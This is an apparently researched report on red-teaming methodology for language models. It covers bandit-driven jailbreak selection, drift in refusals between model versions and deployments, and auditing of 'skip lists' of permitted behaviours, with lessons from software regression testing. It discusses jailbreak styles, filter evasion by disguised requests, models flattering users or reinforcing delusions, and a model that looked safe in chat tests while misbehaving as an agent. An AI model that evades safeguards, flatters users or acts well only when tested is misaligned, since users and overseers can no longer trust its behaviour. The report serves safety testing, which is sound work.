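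Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, trained ten attacking models, each to write in one style, such as slang, misspellings or roleplay. During a test, the program chooses a style, sends a prompt, has a safety classifier judge the response and updates its record. One of the two selection rules they tried picks the style with the highest value of

s/n + √(2 ln t / n)

where s is the number of successes for that style, n the number of times the program has tried it, and t the total number of tries. After 20 tries, a style that has worked 6 times out of 12 scores 1.21. A style that has failed both times scores 1.73, so the program tries it again. The second term keeps a couple of early failures from eliminating a style for good.

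This exploration lowers the success rate at first. Against GPT-4o, Red-Bandit succeeded on 29.8% of requests with one try each, while a rival program, Atoxia, succeeded on 48.2%. With ten tries, Red-Bandit reached 93.3% and Atoxia 82.4%. These tests used a list of refusal phrases to judge success, which Nguyen and colleagues found can greatly inflate the rates. On HarmBench, where Ziakas and colleagues used a trained classifier instead, Red-Bandit elicited 65.5% of the behaviours from Llama 2 7B in ten tries. Two older programs that typically need at least 20 queries elicited 7.5% and 5.5%. These are safety tests, but on old models, and the comparisons don't separate the benefit of the selection rule from that of the trained attackers.

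A bandit gives a poor estimate of how strong each technique is because it soon stops trying the ones that fail early. It can also keep returning to one kind of attack. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this repetition by requiring an adaptive search to vary its prompts and cover six categories of failure. The search found 47 failures in GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. The study tested only this model.

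A bandit algorithm that chooses behaviours as well as techniques would keep requesting behaviours the model already permits, because those requests succeed. The tester would learn nothing about the model's refusals from those successes. To prevent this, the tester could count a success only if the model had refused the direct request. Used this way, a skip list improves adaptive selection rather than competing with it.

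### Comparing skip rules on existing results

A tester with a full table of past results can compare many of these methods without sending new prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* describes one such data set, with 6 models, 113 attack programs and 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. After unclear verdicts are excluded, that gives up to 33,900 outcomes, each marked as a success or a refusal by a GPT-4 judge. A researcher could hide part of the table, apply a rule for choosing which cells to reveal, and count what the rule missed. The same data could show how many obtainable behaviours each rule finds for a given number of tests and whether the rule changes the ranking of the attacks.

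To test a skip list, the researcher would also need the models' responses to the 50 direct requests, unless one of the 113 programs leaves the request unchanged. Stanford AIMS Lab displays a grid with one cell per model and request, for 48 requests, so the comparison requires the underlying records. The researcher would also need to check the labels, since at least two of the displayed examples are plain refusals labelled as successes. The six models date from 2024 or earlier, so a rule that does well on them would still need to be tested on current ones.

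### What each method assumes

| Method | What it assumes | Where researchers measured the results |
|---|---|---|
| Skip list | The direct requests show correctly what the model permits, and attacks on those behaviours would reveal nothing the tester needs | Safety tests of the separate assumptions |
| Lower prompt cap, fewer generations | Failures are common enough to appear in a smaller sample | No error published by garak or NVIDIA |
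| Probe tiers | The maintainers' ranking of importance suits this model and this operator | No error published by garak or NVIDIA |
| Random sampling with a funnel | Attacks worth finding are not too rare, and they work on many requests in a domain | Safety tests |
| Expert-guided search | The expert's past experience applies to the new model | Safety tests |
| Prompts that broke other models | Different models share weaknesses | Safety tests |
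| Item response theory | A few broad traits predict a model's responses, and new models resemble those used for calibration | Capability tests first, then safety tests |
| Bandit selection | Early successes predict later ones, and the judge's immediate verdicts are reliable | Safety tests, mostly on older models |

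## How permitted behaviours change between model versions and deployments

A skip list records what a model permitted when it was tested with direct requests. The developer may later retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, and an operator may run it with different settings. Any of these changes can make the model refuse something it used to permit. A tester who still uses the old list will then skip adversarial tests of the new refusal, even though nobody has tested it.

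### Two versions of Grok

Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of June 29, 2026, and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. Using the attacks their expert put together, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they found about as many or more in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. The random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5.

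These counts measure how well the two versions resisted attacks, not what they permitted on direct request. Timm and colleagues published direct-request results for Grok 4.5 but not for Grok 4.3, so readers can't tell whether the newer version refuses more plain biology questions. A filter blocked over 80% of the plain biology requests to Grok 4.5 and may account for the improvement, but there is no matching figure for Grok 4.3.

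The fall to zero also depends on the strict 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak and on the judges. The judges did worst in biology, where they missed a third of the successful responses. An attack could therefore work on many biology requests without being counted as a universal jailbreak.

A tester who reused the Grok 4.3 results for Grok 4.5 would have reported ten biology jailbreaks that no longer met the threshold. Reusing the older results would have given the right count for Anthropic and OpenAI, because Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 or in the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers could not have known in advance which developers' results would still hold for the newer models.

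### Changes in what models answer on direct request

To measure a change in direct compliance, a researcher has to send the same plain requests to both versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They also tried one jailbreak on each version. The table shows the share of questions each version answered.

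| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

A skip list made for GPT-4 in March would have covered 21 of every 100 questions. By June, the model refused at least 16 of those 21. The jailbreak still got answers to 31 of every 100 questions in June, and GPT-4 refused at least 26 of these when asked directly. The published rates don't show how many of those refused questions were on the March list. The tester would have missed none of the refusals that the jailbreak bypassed if there was no overlap, but more than half of them if 16 were on the list.

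GPT-3.5 moved in the opposite direction. A list of the questions it answered in March would have covered only two of every 100, and by June it answered at least six others. A tester using the March list would have wasted some attacks on those six. The models are more than three years old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but two models from the same company did change in opposite directions within three months.

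More recent measurements show sudden changes on single topics. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that every two weeks asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages about 421 social issues. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the passages. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, which fits OpenAI's stated policy. But the system also detected changes OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse many more passages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse passages about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues suggest political events at the time as possible reasons but don't claim to have found the cause.

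They group the issues into 52 categories, so a change within one category barely moves the overall refusal rate. A tester who checked only the overall rate before reusing a skip list could easily miss such a change. Whether the old list would then hide a failure depends on the intended policy. Most operators presumably want a model to repeat an encyclopedia article on request. For them, the new refusals are over-refusals, and an attack that gets past one does no harm. These measurements are therefore good evidence that refusals can change quickly and without notice, but not that models often start refusing harmful requests they used to grant.

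In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent 726 adversarial prompts containing harmful requests to two generations of four commercial model families and had people rate the responses. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused outright substantially less often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but Alibaba's Qwen Omni refused more often than Qwen VL Plus. A tester therefore can't assume that refusals will rise or fall with a new version. A fall in outright refusals also doesn't mean an equal rise in compliance, because a model can answer a harmful prompt harmlessly. The raters gave such answers the same score as refusals.

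Other evidence suggests that behaviour is stable between versions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal and compliance differ less between generations of one model family than between families. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, the over-refusal rate on a test of toxic language rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. The paper concludes that one version of a model is reasonably representative of others that went through similar safety training.

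Even if a model family's average rate is stable across versions, that doesn't justify reusing a skip list, because the permitted behaviours may differ. Suppose one version permits ten of 100 behaviours and the next permits a different ten. The rate is 10% both times, but the old list would skip attacks on ten behaviours that the new version refuses. For a family like Llama, which complied with almost nothing harmful in this test, the list would be nearly empty, so reusing it could do little harm. The risk is greatest for models that permit many behaviours, which are also the models where a skip list saves the most work.

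### What an operator can change

Operators often *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on a narrower set of examples. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. Kaplan trained one version on correct answers and another on subtly harmful ones, then sent each version 35 plain harmful requests unrelated to the training.

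| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% |
| Fine-tuned on correct medical advice | 78.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmful medical advice | 62.3% |

With 35 requests, the test can reliably detect only differences of at least 11 to 23 percentage points or so, depending on the comparison. The drop after training on correct advice is in the expected direction, but it could therefore be chance. Kaplan cites Qi and colleagues (2024), who showed that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken a model's safety training.

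These rates suggest that the unmodified model complied with four or five of the 35 requests and the version trained on harmful advice with about 13. A tester who made a skip list from the unmodified model and used it on the fine-tuned one would attack eight or nine requests needlessly. A company that fine-tunes a model, tests it and then goes back to the unmodified version could make a worse mistake by still skipping the 13 or so requests on its list, because the unmodified model refuses at least eight or nine of them.

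A setting can change a model's behaviour more than retraining does. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off to save time and money. Kaplan trained further versions of the model on mixtures of correct and harmful medical advice, then asked each one new medical questions with reasoning on and off. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model labelled harmful.

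| Share of harmful answers in the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 7% | 54% |

Both figures in each row come from the same trained model. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the judge recognised only 77% of the harmful answers in a sample from the training data's creators. Someone testing the 75% version with reasoning off might well conclude that it gives harmful medical advice on direct request, and skip the adversarial tests. If the operator then released the product with reasoning on, it would almost never give such advice when simply asked, but nobody would have checked whether an attack could elicit it.

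There is some reason to think a jailbreak could undo the protective effect of reasoning. Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity, which shifted steadily as the share of harmful training data grew, even where the answers with reasoning on stayed safe. The training had changed the model, and the reasoning kept most of that change out of its answers. However, Kaplan did not try any jailbreaks, and the experiment covers one small reasoning model, so it is unknown how easily an attack could undo the effect.

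Other changes to a deployment vary in their effects. Kaplan placed 100 earlier exchanges full of harmful medical advice in the conversation before each test question and found little or no change when reasoning was on. But a short safety instruction in the system prompt made a large difference in Broadwater and Broadwater's tests. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that compressing a model after testing can make it comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, though only with models that an attacker had prepared for this.

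When an operator adds a filter, it may block plain requests for a formerly permitted behaviour, but the model behind it is the same one that complied before. An attacker needs only a technique that the filter doesn't detect. Timm and colleagues warn that people can often get past text filters by disguising a request or phrasing it indirectly, and recommend combining filters with other safeguards. The new filter may be the only safeguard for behaviours on an old skip list, and testers who follow that list will omit the attacks that would test the filter.

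### Why a safety improvement makes an old list dangerous

In the earlier example, a model permitted 30 of 100 behaviours and the tester attacked the other 70. Suppose the developer releases a new version that refuses 20 of those 30. Attacks would break 12 of the 20 new refusals and 7 of the original 70. The tester can handle the new version in three ways.

| What the tester does | Attack success rate | Behaviours reported as obtainable |
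|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old list and assumes that all 30 are still permitted | 7 of 70 (10%) | 37 |
| Repeats the direct requests but still attacks only the original 70 | 7 of 70 (10%) | 17 |
| Repeats the direct requests and attacks all 90 refused behaviours | 19 of 90 (21%) | 29 |

Users can obtain 29 behaviours from the new version, ten by asking and 19 by using an attack. A tester who uses the old list misses 12 of the 19 successful attacks and reports less than half the true success rate. If the tester doesn't repeat the direct requests, the total number of obtainable behaviours is also too high, because it includes eight that the model no longer provides. If they do repeat them, the total is too low, because it omits the 12 behaviours that the model now refuses when asked directly but still provides under attack.

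Before the update, the list was harmless because the model refused none of the 30 behaviours on it. The safety improvement made the model refuse 20 behaviours it had previously permitted, all of them on the list. If the developer made this change because the tester had reported the 30 permitted behaviours, then successful testing made the list out of date.

A more permissive new version causes a different and usually smaller problem. Suppose it permits ten of the 70 behaviours that the previous version refused. The tester then runs some unneeded attacks and may credit them with answers that the model now gives without them. The report would then attribute those failures to the wrong cause, but it would probably still include them.

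The example assumes that attacks break 60% of the new refusals but only 10% of the original ones. This gap is plausible if developers have already attacked and repaired the older refusals, or if they produced the new ones by adding a filter to an otherwise unchanged model. Even if attacks broke only 10% of the new refusals, a tester using the old list would still miss two failures.

None of the studies of changing models described here used a skip list. They show that models start to refuse requests they used to answer, which is the condition for a hidden failure, but they don't measure how often testers have missed one.

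### Updates without a new name

The two-version example assumes that the tester knows there is a new version. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a large change in a model whose name stayed the same. They studied long conversations in which a simulated user shows signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. They counted how often the model made things worse, for example by flattering the user or treating a delusion as true, and how often it pushed back or suggested getting help.

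In August 2025, the model OpenAI offered developers as gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on 14 conversation starters. In October, the model offered under the same name showed more helpful than harmful behaviour on the same starters, by a similar margin. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, so small differences in procedure might have contributed. But results for an older model, chatgpt-4o-latest, stayed roughly the same, so procedure is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

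Kirgis and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmful requests. Still, a tester could reasonably have recorded in August that the model reinforces delusions without any attack, and put that behaviour on a skip list. By October, the model was pushing back much more, so it had become worth testing whether a roleplay could stop it from doing so. The tester could not have learned this from the model's name.

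Behaviour can also change within services that pass requests on to several companies' models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes a way to look for such changes by counting the different values of an identifier, the system fingerprint, returned during one conversation. More than one value can mean that the service has silently switched models. A constant value is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since it doesn't rule out a change in a filter or in the product around the model.

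### A changed judge

The observed policy can also change while the model stays the same, if the tester replaces the judge. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel when the same judge scores a model before and after a change. The formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for a judge's reported rate shows how far this holds. If the judge recognises a share t of compliant responses and wrongly reports a share e of the others, then

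change in reported rate = (t − e) × change in true rate

With t = 0.8 and e = 0.1, a fall in true compliance from 30% to 10% appears as a fall from 31% to 17%, a measured drop of 14 points instead of 20. Using the same judge therefore helps detect that a model has changed, but individual entries on a skip list can still be wrong because the judge will probably repeat its mistakes.

If the tester switches to a stricter judge with t = 0.6 and e = 0.02, the reported rate for a model that still complies 30% of the time falls from 31% to 19%, and the tester may think the model has improved. More seriously, the old skip list contains behaviours that the new judge would count as refused, so the run leaves out attacks on them. A tester who made a skip list for Vicuna-7B with Nguyen and colleagues' phrase list and then switched to their trained classifier would skip at least 13 requests that the classifier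 doesn't count as permitted.

Keeping the same judge can also fail if a new version of the model declines requests differently. A fall in outright refusals, for example, might mean that the new version gives harmless answers instead. If so, a judge that relies on a list of refusal phrases will count those answers as compliance, and more behaviours will appear to be permitted. A tester who rebuilds the skip list with that judge will then skip attacks on behaviours the model doesn't permit.

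### Lists copied to another deployment

A list of permitted behaviours made for one product may not fit another, even when both use the same model. Kirgis and colleagues compared OpenAI's models on the ChatGPT website with the versions OpenAI offers developers for evaluating the website's behaviour. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour in the developer version as on the website, where it also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. A tester who makes a list through the developer interface, where automatic testing is easy, therefore can't correct it for the website by assuming the website is always safer.

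The results are based on 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two people who graded each conversation agreed only moderately. But the main findings were the same whether the researchers used one person's grades, the other's, or a language model's.

The behaviours a model permits can also differ between chat and agent deployments, where it carries out tasks with tools. Kaplan describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent. A list of behaviours it permits as an agent would include things it now refuses in chat. If a company used that list to decide which tests its chatbot could skip, it would not test whether attacks could get past the refusals that the safety training had just produced.

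garak's documentation starts from the same point, that a target is usually a model inside a larger system whose context decides which behaviours are acceptable. But its policy format has no place for that context, so an entry copied to another project doesn't show which system prompt, filter, reasoning setting or judge produced it, or on what date, unless the tester records these separately.

### Stored results and results from earlier models

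Testers can also reuse old answers by accident. To save money, a test program may store the responses to direct requests and reuse them in later runs. If it stores them under the model's name, a run on gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 would have used the answers from August. The tester would think the list was new because the program had just rebuilt it, but every entry would describe the old behaviour.

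A developer may also deliberately reuse a test result because a new model resembles an earlier one. How safe this is depends on whether the result concerns ability or refusal. If thorough tests show that a model lacks the knowledge to design a working explosive, no jailbreak can make it supply that knowledge, and a new version with no greater ability probably can't supply it either. A refusal doesn't give the same assurance, because a new version can have the same knowledge as the old one but refuse different requests. A developer who assumes that ability hasn't changed therefore has a reason to skip some tests of dangerous knowledge, but not to reuse a list of what the model permits.

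Settings matter even when testers save effort within a single study. Timm and colleagues first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, because pilot tests had suggested that both were robust, and planned to retest promising attacks at a high level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the first screen was more likely to keep an attack that would fail at the high level than to discard one that would work there. But if a tester makes a skip list at a low reasoning level and applies it at a high one, the model may refuse behaviours it previously permitted, and the tester will have skipped the attacks on those refusals.

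## What software testing has found about skipped tests and known failures

Software engineers face much the same decision whenever they change a program. They rerun a collection of tests, called a *test suite*, to check whether the change has broken something that used to work. This is *regression testing*, and it can be slow. *An Empirical Study of JUnit Test-Suite Reduction* (Zhang, Marinov and colleagues, 2011) cites a company that needed nearly seven weeks to run the full suite for one product.

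Engineers have two main ways to run fewer tests. In *regression test selection*, they choose the tests that a change could affect. In *test-suite reduction*, they remove tests that seem redundant, without knowing what the next change will be. Reusing a skip list on a new model version is closer to reduction, because the list was made before the change.

### When an omitted test cannot reveal a fault

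Rothermel and Harrold (1997), in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, call a selection method *safe* if it picks every test in the suite that could reveal a fault in the changed program. A safe method may also pick some tests that can't reveal a fault.

Their method needs a record of which parts of the program each test runs. In one example, a short procedure that averages the numbers in a file has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1, which should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. A programmer adds a statement to the code that handles errors and accidentally deletes one from the code that handles valid numbers. The method compares the old and new versions from the first statement onwards, stops wherever they differ, and looks up the tests that reached that point. It selects the second and third tests and leaves out the first, because the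 empty file never reaches either change.

Skipping a test loses nothing if it would run exactly the same statements on the new version as on the old, because it would give the same correct answer. This holds only if the test passed on the old version, is still valid for the new one and runs under the same conditions. Rothermel and Harrold use the term *controlled regression testing* for the last requirement, that everything that could affect the result, apart from the code, stays the same.

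A tester has no such record for a retrained language model. An ordinary program runs different statements for different inputs, but a language model processes every prompt with the same network, or with overlapping parts of it, and retraining can change numbers throughout that network. Any prompt could then get a different response, so the only safe choice is to run every test. Ordinary software can have the same problem when a change comes early enough. If the programmer adds a check at the start of the averaging procedure, Rothermel and Harrold's method selects all three tests. Editing a system prompt is comparable because the system prompt accompanies every request.

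Controlled conditions are also hard to achieve, because an unchanged model can fail a test it passed an hour earlier, even at temperature 0.

Safe selection may still work for the ordinary code around a model. Suppose a developer changes only the part of a chat application that reads PDF files. Tests that never open a PDF don't run the changed code, so the tester can skip them as long as the model, its settings and its filters stay the same.

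### How much reduced suites have missed

When nobody can prove that leaving out tests is safe, researchers have to measure how many more faults go undetected without them. Early studies of test-suite reduction disagreed. In *Effect of test set minimization on fault detection effectiveness* (1998), Wong, Horgan and colleagues shrank test sets without changing their *coverage*, a measure of how much of the program the tests run. They found little or no loss in fault detection. *Test set size minimization and fault detection effectiveness* (1999), a case study of a space application by Wong and colleagues, also found that the smaller test sets detected almost as many faults. Rothermel and colleagues, however, found that reduction can severely lower fault detection.

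The choice of programs and tests may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies mainly used small C programs and test suites that researchers had generated in the laboratory. Their own study used 19 versions of four Java programs, with suites that developers had built up over time and faults inserted by hand. The smaller suites detected nearly as many faults as the full ones, which partly supports Wong's conclusion. The results depended little on which of four algorithms chose the tests, and much more on whether the researchers removed individual tests or whole groups of them. This second choice resembles the one between skipping prompts and skipping behaviours.

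Inserted faults are a limited substitute for real ones, because a real change can introduce several faults at once, in places nobody thought to examine. Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, therefore studied 1,478 failed builds from 32 open-source Java projects. A *build* assembles the program after a change and runs its tests. The researchers reduced the test suites from earlier versions of each project and checked which faults the reduced suites would have detected in the later failed builds. In up to 52.2% of failed builds, the reduced suite missed at least one fault that the full suite had detected.

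That figure is the most pessimistic because it counts every failing test as a separate fault. In one build of a web framework, nine tests failed, and reduction would have removed eight of them. All nine failed for the same reason and a one-line change fixed them, so the remaining test would have been enough to reveal the fault. Another build of the same framework had only one failing test, which reduction would have removed, so the developers would have seen no failure.

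Stable results on artificial faults are weak evidence that an old selection of tests is still adequate. *Balancing Trade-Offs in Test-Suite Reduction* (Shi, Gyori and colleagues, 2014) followed 18 projects through 3,590 changes. Reduction based on coverage removed an average of 62.9% of the tests and lost up to 20.5% of the artificial faults that the full suites detected. In later versions, fault detection fell by a median of at most 0.76 percentage points. But the 2018 study found that the usual measures of a reduced suite's quality, taken when the suite is made, poorly predict which real failures it will miss. A record of the suite's past misses predicted them somewhat better, though still not well.

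These percentages don't carry over to language models. A skip list is also more drastic because it removes every attack on a behaviour, whereas reduction that preserves coverage keeps at least one test for every statement that the full suite ran.

As a precaution, software testers can keep the full test suite and run it less often. In 2014, Shi and colleagues described running a reduced suite after every change during the day and the full suite at night. A red team could similarly use a skip list for routine runs and send every attack before a release. In the earlier example with 100 behaviours and 20 techniques, a full run takes 10,000 responses and a shortened run takes 7,500. Ten shortened runs and one full run would take 85,000 responses, 23% fewer than the 110,000 needed for eleven full runs.

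### Selecting tests by prediction

*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes how Facebook uses a machine-learning model's predictions to choose some of its mobile app tests to run each time a developer submits a change. Facebook keeps the chance of picking a test that would have detected a regression at 99% or higher. This is a weaker standard than safety, because it allows up to one regression in 100 to get past the selected tests. Facebook also runs other automated checks, which may find some of what the selected tests miss.

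To estimate such a percentage, engineers need to know what the skipped tests would have found. A red team that always skips the same attacks never collects that information, so it could not tell whether its skip list met a 99% target.

Research on retrained robot controllers is closer to the problem of changing models. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, simulated robots that perform a task in four phases, each with its own separately trained neural network. They replaced one network with a retrained version and asked whether the whole sequence still worked as well. Comparing source code can't answer this, so they measure the safety of rules for choosing which tests to run. They call a rule safe on a given set of cases if it never omits a test that would have shown a fault.

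The shorter test tries the new network only on its own phase of the task. On 48 updates, it gave the right verdict 36 times, as often as rerunning the whole task did. The full reruns were sometimes wrong, partly because they allowed small drops in performance that the reference verdicts counted as faults. A combined rule, which reran the whole task only when the shorter test's result was borderline, was right 39 times and needed half as much testing as always rerunning.

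A direct request is a similarly low-effort test. By analogy, a tester should be most willing to use attacks on behaviours where direct requests gave mixed results, such as three compliant responses out of five. But the combined rule still got nine of 48 cases wrong, which would be too many for dangerous behaviours. A robot's grip is also very different from a chatbot's refusals, so the finding may not carry over.

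Qin and colleagues also tried to save work by measuring how differently the networks behaved, but this failed to identify the network with the greatest effect on the task. A general measure of how two language models differ may likewise fail to show which entries on a skip list are out of date.

### Marking a failure as expected

Programmers often know that a test will fail, because they haven't yet fixed the fault it detects. If it fails in every run, they may stop paying attention to the results. pytest, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, lets them mark such a test as *skipped* or as an *expected failure*. A skipped test doesn't run. An expected failure normally does run, and pytest reports the failure separately without counting it against the suite.

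Skipped tests and expected failures behave differently once somebody fixes the fault. A skipped test still doesn't run, so it doesn't reveal the fix. A test marked as an expected failure runs and now passes. By default, pytest only notes the unexpected pass, but its strict setting reports it as a failure. That is useful because the mark is now wrong and would hide the fault if it came back.

These practices are established in software testing. Applying them to skip lists is an inference, though a fairly direct one. A tester can treat each direct request for a forbidden behaviour as a test that passes if the model refuses. The tester expects this test to fail for behaviours on the skip list. If it passes unexpectedly because the model has started refusing, the tester takes the behaviour off the list and resumes adversarial testing of it.

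If the operator wants the model to provide the behaviour, a new refusal is over-refusal, which the tester should report without restoring the attacks.

pytest also lets a programmer specify which error a test should fail with. If the test fails in some other way, pytest reports an ordinary failure. A skip list needs the same precision. The expected result should be a response that contains the forbidden content, so a vague answer or a server error should prompt someone to look at the entry again.

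### Rechecking the direct requests

In the 100-behaviour example, rechecking the 30 permitted behaviours by sending each direct request five times takes 150 responses, compared with 3,000 for attacking them with 20 techniques.

In the earlier two-version example, the new version refused 20 of the 30 behaviours, and attacks could break 12 of those refusals. If the judge scored the responses correctly, the tester would find the 20 refusals by rechecking. The tester would then spend 2,000 responses attacking them and could find the 12 failures that would have been missed using the old list. The 10 behaviours that the model still permits would stay on the list, saving 1,000 responses, or 850 after subtracting the 150 used for rechecking.

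Rechecking only the listed behaviours doesn't show whether the model has begun to permit any of the other 70. To find out, the tester can send all 100 direct requests, which takes 500 responses.

Because responses vary, the tester also has to decide how many refusals justify restoring the attacks. Suppose the judge reports compliance for 95% of responses to a permitted behaviour, independently. If one refusal in five responses is enough, the tester will restore the attacks for an unchanged behaviour 23% of the time. With 30 such behaviours, the tester would restore the attacks for about seven of them needlessly and use nearly 700 responses on those attacks.

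Requiring two refusals lowers that 23% to 2%. But if the model now refuses a behaviour half the time, the two-refusal rule leaves it on the list in 19% of runs, compared with 3% under the one-refusal rule. For dangerous behaviours, the extra attacks are probably worth the money.

### Auditing the skipped attacks

A recheck does not catch every mistake. In the two-version example, if the new version gives harmless answers instead of outright refusals, a poor judge may still count them as compliance, and the 12 failures would stay hidden.

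A tester can look for such mistakes by running a random sample of the skipped attacks. If there are h hidden failures and the tester retests each with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of selecting at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^h

The 30 skipped behaviours and 20 techniques make 600 combinations. The table assumes that each of the 12 failures would be exposed by exactly one technique, and that the tester samples five responses per selected combination.

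| Share of skipped combinations retested | Average extra responses | Chance of selecting at least one failure | Chance of finding one if each retest has a 50% chance of reproducing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 600 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

A tester who selects a failure for retesting will find it only if the attack works again and the tester recognises that it worked. If half of the retests fail to reproduce the problem, the tester needs a sample twice as large for the same chance of finding one. But several techniques may break the same refusal. If three techniques would expose each of the 12 failures, a 10% sample would include at least one of the 36 failing combinations with probability 0.98.

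For the audit, a person or a better judge than the original needs to compare the direct answer with the one an attack obtains. If the original judge mistakes a harmless direct answer for compliance, it will record compliance for both that answer and the attack's harmful one, and the audit will seem to show no difference. The comparison could also reveal attacks that make an already harmful answer worse.

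A single hidden failure is much harder to find. With a 10% sample, the tester has a one-in-ten chance of selecting it in each run and needs 22 runs to have a 90% chance of selecting it at least once. This works only if the tester draws a new sample each time, because a fixed sample would never test the other 90%.

Even if the audit tests 60 of the 600 combinations and finds no failures, nearly 30 combinations could still fail at the usual 95% confidence level. If the audit does find a failure, the tester should restore every attack on that behaviour and check for the same mistake elsewhere on the list, because the same faulty judge may have produced many of the entries.

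Random sampling is a standard statistical method, but using it to audit skipped attacks on language models is an inference. The right sample size depends on how serious a missed failure would be. Facebook runs the tests of its artificial faults outside peak hours, and a red team with its own servers could make its audits less of a burden by doing the same.

### What a skip record should contain

Rothermel and Harrold quote the testing expert Boris Beizer's warning that testers who cannot recreate the entire test situation may never resolve some faults. Recording the conditions of a test is established practice, and the fields in the table apply it to skip lists. The table's entries describe an invented customer-service assistant.

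| Field | Example entry | What should prompt a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and exact requests | Writing fake product reviews; five requests in English | The tester wants to cover other wordings or languages |
| Intended policy | The model should refuse | The operator changes the policy |
| Model version | The provider's dated identifier, or a checksum of the model file | A new identifier or checksum |
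| System prompt and settings | Prompt version 12; temperature 0.7; reasoning off; no filter; website | A change to any of these |
| Judge | Name, version, instructions and threshold | A different judge or threshold |
| Evidence | 25 of 25 responses compliant; a person read five; stored copies | A refusal during a recheck, or a failure in an audit |
| Date and expiry | Tested October 1; expires October 15 | The expiry date |

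The evidence field should point to the model's responses, because the next tester can't tell from "permitted" alone whether the model complied 25 times out of 25 or once out of two, or whether the judge mistook a lecture for instructions. A tester can also run a new judge on the stored responses to separate a change in the judge from a change in the model.

A program can check most of these fields before each run. If one is missing or no longer matches, the program should run the attacks. This follows the logic of safe test selection, which includes every test that a change might affect. garak's documented method for comparing policies could help find changed verdicts, but not changes in the other fields.

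The expiry date guards against changes that wouldn't show up in the other fields, such as an update to a hosted model that keeps its name. There is no standard expiry period. Hosted models have changed markedly within two or three months, so a list for one should probably last weeks at most. Entries for a downloaded model can last longer if its file and settings stay the same. To renew an expired entry, the tester should send the direct requests again and store the new responses, because putting a new date on the old ones wouldn't show whether the model has changed.
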